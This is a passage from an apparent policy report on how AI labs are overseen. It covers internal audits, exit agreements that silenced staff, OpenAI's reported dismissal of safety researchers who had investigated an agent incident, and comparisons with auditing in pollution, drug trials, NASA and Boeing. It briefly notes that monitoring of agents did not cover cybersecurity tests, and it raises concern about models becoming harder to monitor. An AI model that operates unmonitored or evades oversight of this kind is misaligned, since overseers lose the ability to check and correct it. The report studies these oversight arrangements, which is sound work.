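| The company's decisions | Can a worried employee's warning reach someone who can stop a test? | Reveals little about what the model can do |

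Gomez and colleagues see model audits as the most direct evidence but expect the other two kinds to stay useful for longer. The incidents of 2026 support that expectation. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, monitoring didn't cover cybersecurity tests. An auditor could have found that gap without special knowledge of AI, by comparing a list of where agents ran with a list of where staff monitored them.

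Labs bring out a major model about every 110 days, so an auditor who examined models once a year would see fewer than one in three before release. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different things at different intervals, so that a board might review escalation rules once a year but monitoring every quarter.

They also favor a mixed team, in which an employee leads the audit and brings in outside specialists. This limits how many outsiders see secrets such as a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Companies can restrict access further by letting auditors examine material only in a secure room or for a set period. But each restriction gives the company another way to keep auditors from seeing something embarrassing.

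No lab has published evidence that internal audit made its models safer. Research on ordinary companies is mildly encouraging. Ege (2015) found less misconduct by managers at companies with better internal auditors, though this may be partly because honest managers are more willing to pay for good auditors. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) found that companies had less reliable financial reports when they used internal audit as a training ground for future managers. Auditors who hope to join a department have a reason to audit it leniently. Labs would face the same risk if their safety auditors expected to move into research.

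### Agreements that keep people quiet

None of these arrangements works if people are afraid to speak. Bénabou's model gives companies a reason to protect dissenters before bad news arrives. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged dissent by barring departing employees who signed them from criticizing the company.

In May 2024, *Vox* reported that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticize the company, and never to mention the promise, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained the threat. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back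 anyone's shares.

Anthropic had a milder version. That July one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, confirmed that some of its severance agreements had barred people from criticizing the company or revealing that they had agreed not to. McCandlish said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company was removing the terms, and that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern. In October 2024 Anthropic added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise not to use such agreements to discourage public warnings about safety.

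The two companies applied different amounts of pressure, but both were willing to buy silence from people who had joined to make AI safe. Their leaders may not have thought of this as a safety matter, since such agreements are common in business. Both companies dropped the agreements after outsiders found out about them.

Employees can also face pressure before they leave. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, the people responsible for public advocacy were helping to decide which safety findings outsiders could see.

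### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was examining the incident from outside. Wang managed programs on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

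A week later the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, answered in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and their posts about it give a different account of each case.

| Researcher | What the researcher understood the reason to be | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for an investigation without precedent |
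| Balesni | Contacts with outsiders about keeping AI models easy to monitor | Senior leaders knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistaken click within minutes |

The three also deny leaking a story about Astra to *The Information*, and say the article damaged their own work. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, which it didn't list (*Controversy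 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

More details came out later in October. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and had helped investigate the agents' behavior. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had reason to worry about its secrets.

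Someone leaking designs would use disappearing messages, but so would a security-conscious researcher discussing ordinary work. Once deleted, the messages can't help clear an innocent person. OpenAI may have proof that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. But two of the three people it removed had helped investigate its worst accident, and it has given outsiders no way to check its reasons.

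In a similar case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported. Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, later said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment, and had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI disputed his account. Two such cases don't prove a pattern of retaliation, because companies with valuable secrets dismiss people for leaks, and safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do.

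Whichever side is right, the dismissals affect the remaining staff in the same way. If staff don't know which conversations led to the dismissals, cautious employees will avoid all such conversations, including ones the company wants. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to limit METR's access.

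Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They noted that OpenAI's August reply to earlier questions had left out the two employees' warnings about weak monitoring. The omission supports the objection in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, that labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

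California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks when they report a danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not when they discuss the same danger with a nonprofit. A rule like the one for bank risk officers might help, by requiring a committee of directors to see the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who investigates its accidents. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's committee only after losing their jobs.

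### Can people who share the mission be independent?

A reviewer is independent if their pay, career and standing don't depend on the project going ahead. Few employees with shares in a lab meet that definition, however honest they are. But independence is partly a matter of degree, and people who believe in the mission don't always agree with their employer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives". They also wanted the company to give up any development that would make its models harder to monitor, which could be expensive.

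NASA's flight software testers are another encouraging example. There is no sign that they cared less about spaceflight than their colleagues did, so they probably kept their standards high because of how NASA organized their work.

Lab employees also accept oversight in principle. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts about 50 practices that labs might adopt. Respondents from the labs gave an average score of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. Almost everyone supported outside audits of models. Support was weakest for practices such as notifying other labs and avoiding sudden jumps in capability, which could reduce a company's lead. About a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the standard practice of managing risk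 across a whole company. That fits Robinson's complaint about missing expertise. But supporting a practice in a survey doesn't commit a lab to adopting it, and the labs' staff may have been thinking of practices they already followed.

Robinson considered staying at OpenAI to fight for changes. According to Bot Mutiny, he wrote that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes, let alone make them, and that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside. He lacked time and power, and he would still have lacked them if he had shared fewer of OpenAI's beliefs.

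Shared beliefs cause trouble mainly when they hide the same problem from everyone. Suppose five reviewers each have an independent 60% chance of finding a flaw. Together they miss about 1% of flaws. If one flaw in ten involves a shared assumption that keeps all of them from seeing it, they miss about 11%. Adding five more reviewers like them would reduce that only to about 10%. Adding instead one outsider who doesn't share the assumption, and who also finds 60% of flaws, would reduce it to about 4%. If the outsider knew the systems less well and found only 30% of flaws, the group would miss about 8%.

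## Review from outside the company: auditors, evaluators and boards

Outside reviewers can come to favor a company even though they don't own its shares or work for its managers. Auditors, for example, work for separate firms and the law requires them to be independent, but their judgments still lean toward whoever hires them.

### Why hired outsiders favor the client

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical cases in which a company had stretched the accounting rules. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them and the other half that they worked for a potential investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The gap appeared even though the auditors had no real client and no fee at stake. They also had reason to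 be strict, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The evidence is only moderately strong, since a gap that large would appear by chance about 4 times in 100.

In a second experiment, volunteers played the buyer and seller of a fictional company, each with an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated what the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers put it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers earned a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains and some hoped for future business, but this made no clear difference to their estimates.

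In a third experiment, every adviser earned a flat fee, and the two sides still differed by about $5 million. Advisers knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. More than half bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only a quarter were.

A flat fee therefore doesn't make a reviewer neutral. A $3 reward is a weak test of how people would act with their careers at stake, but the advisers seem to have believed their own estimates. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for this process, in which professionals often don't notice how compromised they have become. Penalties for fraud do little to prevent it, because these professionals don't think they are committing fraud.

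### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that better rules can make outside reviewers more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants that could pollute heavily have to commission a yearly emissions audit for the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its license for false reports, but plants chose and paid their own auditors. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit cost about 40,000 at a typical plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

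Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants, left about half under the old rules, and made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
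- In the second year they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

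Six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the overall reduction, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also inflate the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

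The researchers made the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, but anything else that changed then could have caused the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after engineers rechecked their work there. Many of the same firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result.

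The changes probably also depended on each other. Suppose a lenient report brings an auditor 30 units of future business, and getting caught costs 100. If engineers recheck one report in five, leniency costs the auditor 20 on average, which leaves a gain of 10. Random assignment removes the future business, so the plant would have to offer a bribe of more than 20 to get a lenient report. If nobody rechecked the reports, any bribe would be enough.

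Many of Gujarat's auditors were apparently making up numbers, so money and rechecks could change what they did. The advisers in the earlier experiments believed what they wrote, and paying them for accuracy didn't remove their bias. AI safety judgments involve both problems, false reporting and sincere bias. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model can break into a computer system, much as engineers can repeat a pollution reading, but nobody can recheck in that way whether a company's safeguards are good enough. Gujarat's methods should therefore work better for test results than for the overall judgments that labs base on those results.

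### Drug trials, NASA and Boeing

An outside reviewer's influence also depends on what the reviewer sees and whether anyone has to stop when the reviewer objects.

In a large drug trial, the company usually doesn't know which patients are getting the drug. A committee of outside doctors and statisticians periodically reviews each group's results separately. In commercial trials, the company normally appoints and pays the members. The committee can usually only recommend stopping the trial, but a company that ignored its advice would have to justify that to regulators.

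On November 30, 2006, Pfizer's leaders praised the company's new cholesterol drug, torcetrapib, to investors. Two days later, the trial's committee reported 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. If the drug had made no difference, a gap that large would have appeared only about one time in 100. Pfizer ended the program the day of the committee's report, after spending about $800 million on it.

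The company had chosen and paid the people who stopped its drug, the same arrangement that had failed in Gujarat. But a rule written before the trial set how large a gap in deaths should stop it, and the committee saw the results first. Members of these committees also usually have careers elsewhere. These protections aren't perfect. In 1999 the committee for a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx saw that 79 patients taking it had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on another drug, and let the trial continue. The chair's family owned Merck shares, but this may not have affected the decision, since the gap could be explained at the time by the other drug protecting the heart.

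The *Columbia* investigators wanted the independent technical authority to have direct funding from NASA headquarters and sole power to waive technical requirements. NASA set up a version under its chief engineer, but the administrator still made the final decision. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the chief safety officer recommended against launching *Discovery* until NASA had redesigned part of the foam on its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could have waited for rescue at the space station. *Discovery* returned safely.

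Griffin at least heard the objection before he decided, unlike the officials who launched *Challenger*. It is harder to tell whether the new authority made the shuttle safer. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a shuttle, but the chance of that was 68% even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights.

Boeing shows what can happen when a regulator hands its work to the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and selected them under FAA supervision. They could see far more than government engineers and formally had the power to refuse approval. During development, Boeing strengthened software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down and relied on a single sensor. Key FAA officials didn't learn the full extent of the change. Faulty sensor readings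 activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

Congressional investigators found a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did this work for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The FAA could have withheld the plane's certificate, but it depended on Boeing for the information that would have justified doing so. In 2020 Congress made Boeing's choice of these employees subject to FAA approval.

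### What AI labs have set up

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab, with access to its models, staff and documents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September 2026. In November he wrote that the work had begun, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators with employee-like access could examine more than a model's test scores. Gomez and colleagues found in 2025 that outside checks on AI companies mostly covered narrow technical questions, and they saw little sign that anyone examined how the companies made decisions. But Anthropic adopted the arrangement voluntarily, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on a model.

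Outside reviewers can be useful even without a veto, because they can help readers decide how much to trust a company's findings. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Claude had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

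OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. It has final authority over new model releases, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). It is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and holds a significant stake in it, so a long delay could cost the Foundation money too. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, safety decisions must come before financial ones. But Fortune (2025) reported that in late 2025, three of the committee's four members also sat on the company's board. The fourth, its chair Zico Kolter, could attend that board's meetings as an observer. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

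Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. He has said that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Sincere dissenters like him can improve a group's decisions, but he is only one member of the committee.

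VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that in November 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. Under his proposals, a lab would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs should have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. That would place the burden of proof on the company, as Thiokol's engineers had expected in their own case.

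| Reviewer | Who appoints them | Who pays | What they see | Can they stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial committee | Usually the company | Usually the company | Results for each group, before the company does | In practice, yes |
| NASA's technical authority | NASA's administrator | Headquarters, in the investigators' plan | Engineering data and requests for waivers | Yes, unless the administrator overrules them |
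| Boeing's delegated staff | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing | Boeing's designs and tests | On paper |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic and the evaluator, by agreement | Also a matter for agreement | About as much as an employee | No |
| OpenAI's committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation, which part-owns the company | Briefings from company leaders, and company board meetings | Yes, for releases |
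| Reviewers under Amodei's proposals | Probably the lab, if the law follows Anthropic's earlier framework | Still to be settled | Risk assessments, test results and the inside of the lab | The government could |

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks each developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator, and asks governments and industry to make sure evaluators have funding and access. The developer would still choose its own reviewer, as the plants in Gujarat did. A law could instead require a regulator to collect a fee from every developer, assign evaluators at random and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would help less if there were only three or four capable evaluators, but rechecking needs only two.

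### Sacks and regulatory capture

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

The concern has a real basis, because audits have fixed costs that a rich company can bear more easily than a new one. Amodei says Anthropic has already taken steps toward following his framework voluntarily, so a law would probably require less change from it than from some rivals. Karpf, who wants AI companies regulated, also objects to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic is winning the race.

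But the charge fits some proposals better than others. A wait of 60 to 90 days would take up more than half of the usual 110 days between a lab's major models. It would be hardest on the companies that rely most on their own models for research, probably including Anthropic. A government that can block training can also block Anthropic's. The proposals are most open to capture where a lab can choose its reviewer or help write the tests. Assigning reviewers at random would reduce a lab's control over who reviews it.

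Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, than on government approval. The European Union's stricter liability rules take effect on December 9. Liability gives a company a reason to find its own mistakes without making it wait for an official review. It works less well for the disasters that frontier safety frameworks cover, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost. It is also a weaker incentive for managers who honestly underestimate a risk, since they will underestimate the lawsuits too.

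Sacks doubts that such disasters are likely. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he calls the fear of AI "a panic". If he is right, compulsory review would mostly add delay. He and Amodei therefore disagree partly about the size of the risk, which no method of choosing auditors can settle.

### Knowledge, speed and social ties

The FAA delegated some of its certification work to Boeing employees, partly because they knew the planes better than the regulators did. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. AI evaluators face a similar gap in knowledge. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behavior, warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify labs' claims about loss of control.

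Labs have shown that they can give more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. Such a statement lets readers judge whether a company has hidden something that matters. Labs still have to weigh this access against the risk of leaks.

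Outside reviewers can also be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block the model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. Whether reviews finished before release would then depend on the agency's staffing. Suppose five labs each release a model every 110 days, or about 17 a year altogether, and a team needs eight weeks to evaluate one. Two teams could evaluate about 13, so about four models would come out each year without a finished review. A third team would be enough to keep up. Barring release until the agency finishes would ensure that every released model had been reviewed, but it would let an understaffed agency hold up safe models indefinitely.

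Reviewers and labs also have personal and professional ties. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, whose work includes reviewing Anthropic. He writes with respect of Evan Hubinger, his manager at Anthropic. None of this is improper. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them learned how at or near a lab. But people who have worked together may share assumptions, and a reviewer may find it hard to write that a friend's safeguards are inadequate. In the experiment, advisers who never met their clients seemed about $2 million less biased than the others, though the difference could have been chance. Reviewers from aviation or banking would have fewer such ties, and could examine how a lab handles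 warnings even if they couldn't test its models.

Evaluators may also have a mission. Benton believes that AI could permanently disempower humanity within a few years, and hopes that independent checks will change the companies' incentives. Someone with those views has a reason to find danger, just as a lab has a reason to find safety. That can be useful, since a reviewer who expects trouble is less likely to skip a revealing test, but it also gives a lab an easier way to dismiss the findings. Rechecks would catch an evaluator who exaggerates as well as one who is lenient, at least for tests that another team can repeat.

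Dependence on labs pushes evaluators in the other direction. When access is voluntary, even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to avoid offending the company if it wants to be invited back. METR was not paid for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but it still needed OpenAI's permission for access. A legal right of access would remove that pressure, whatever the evaluator thinks about AI.
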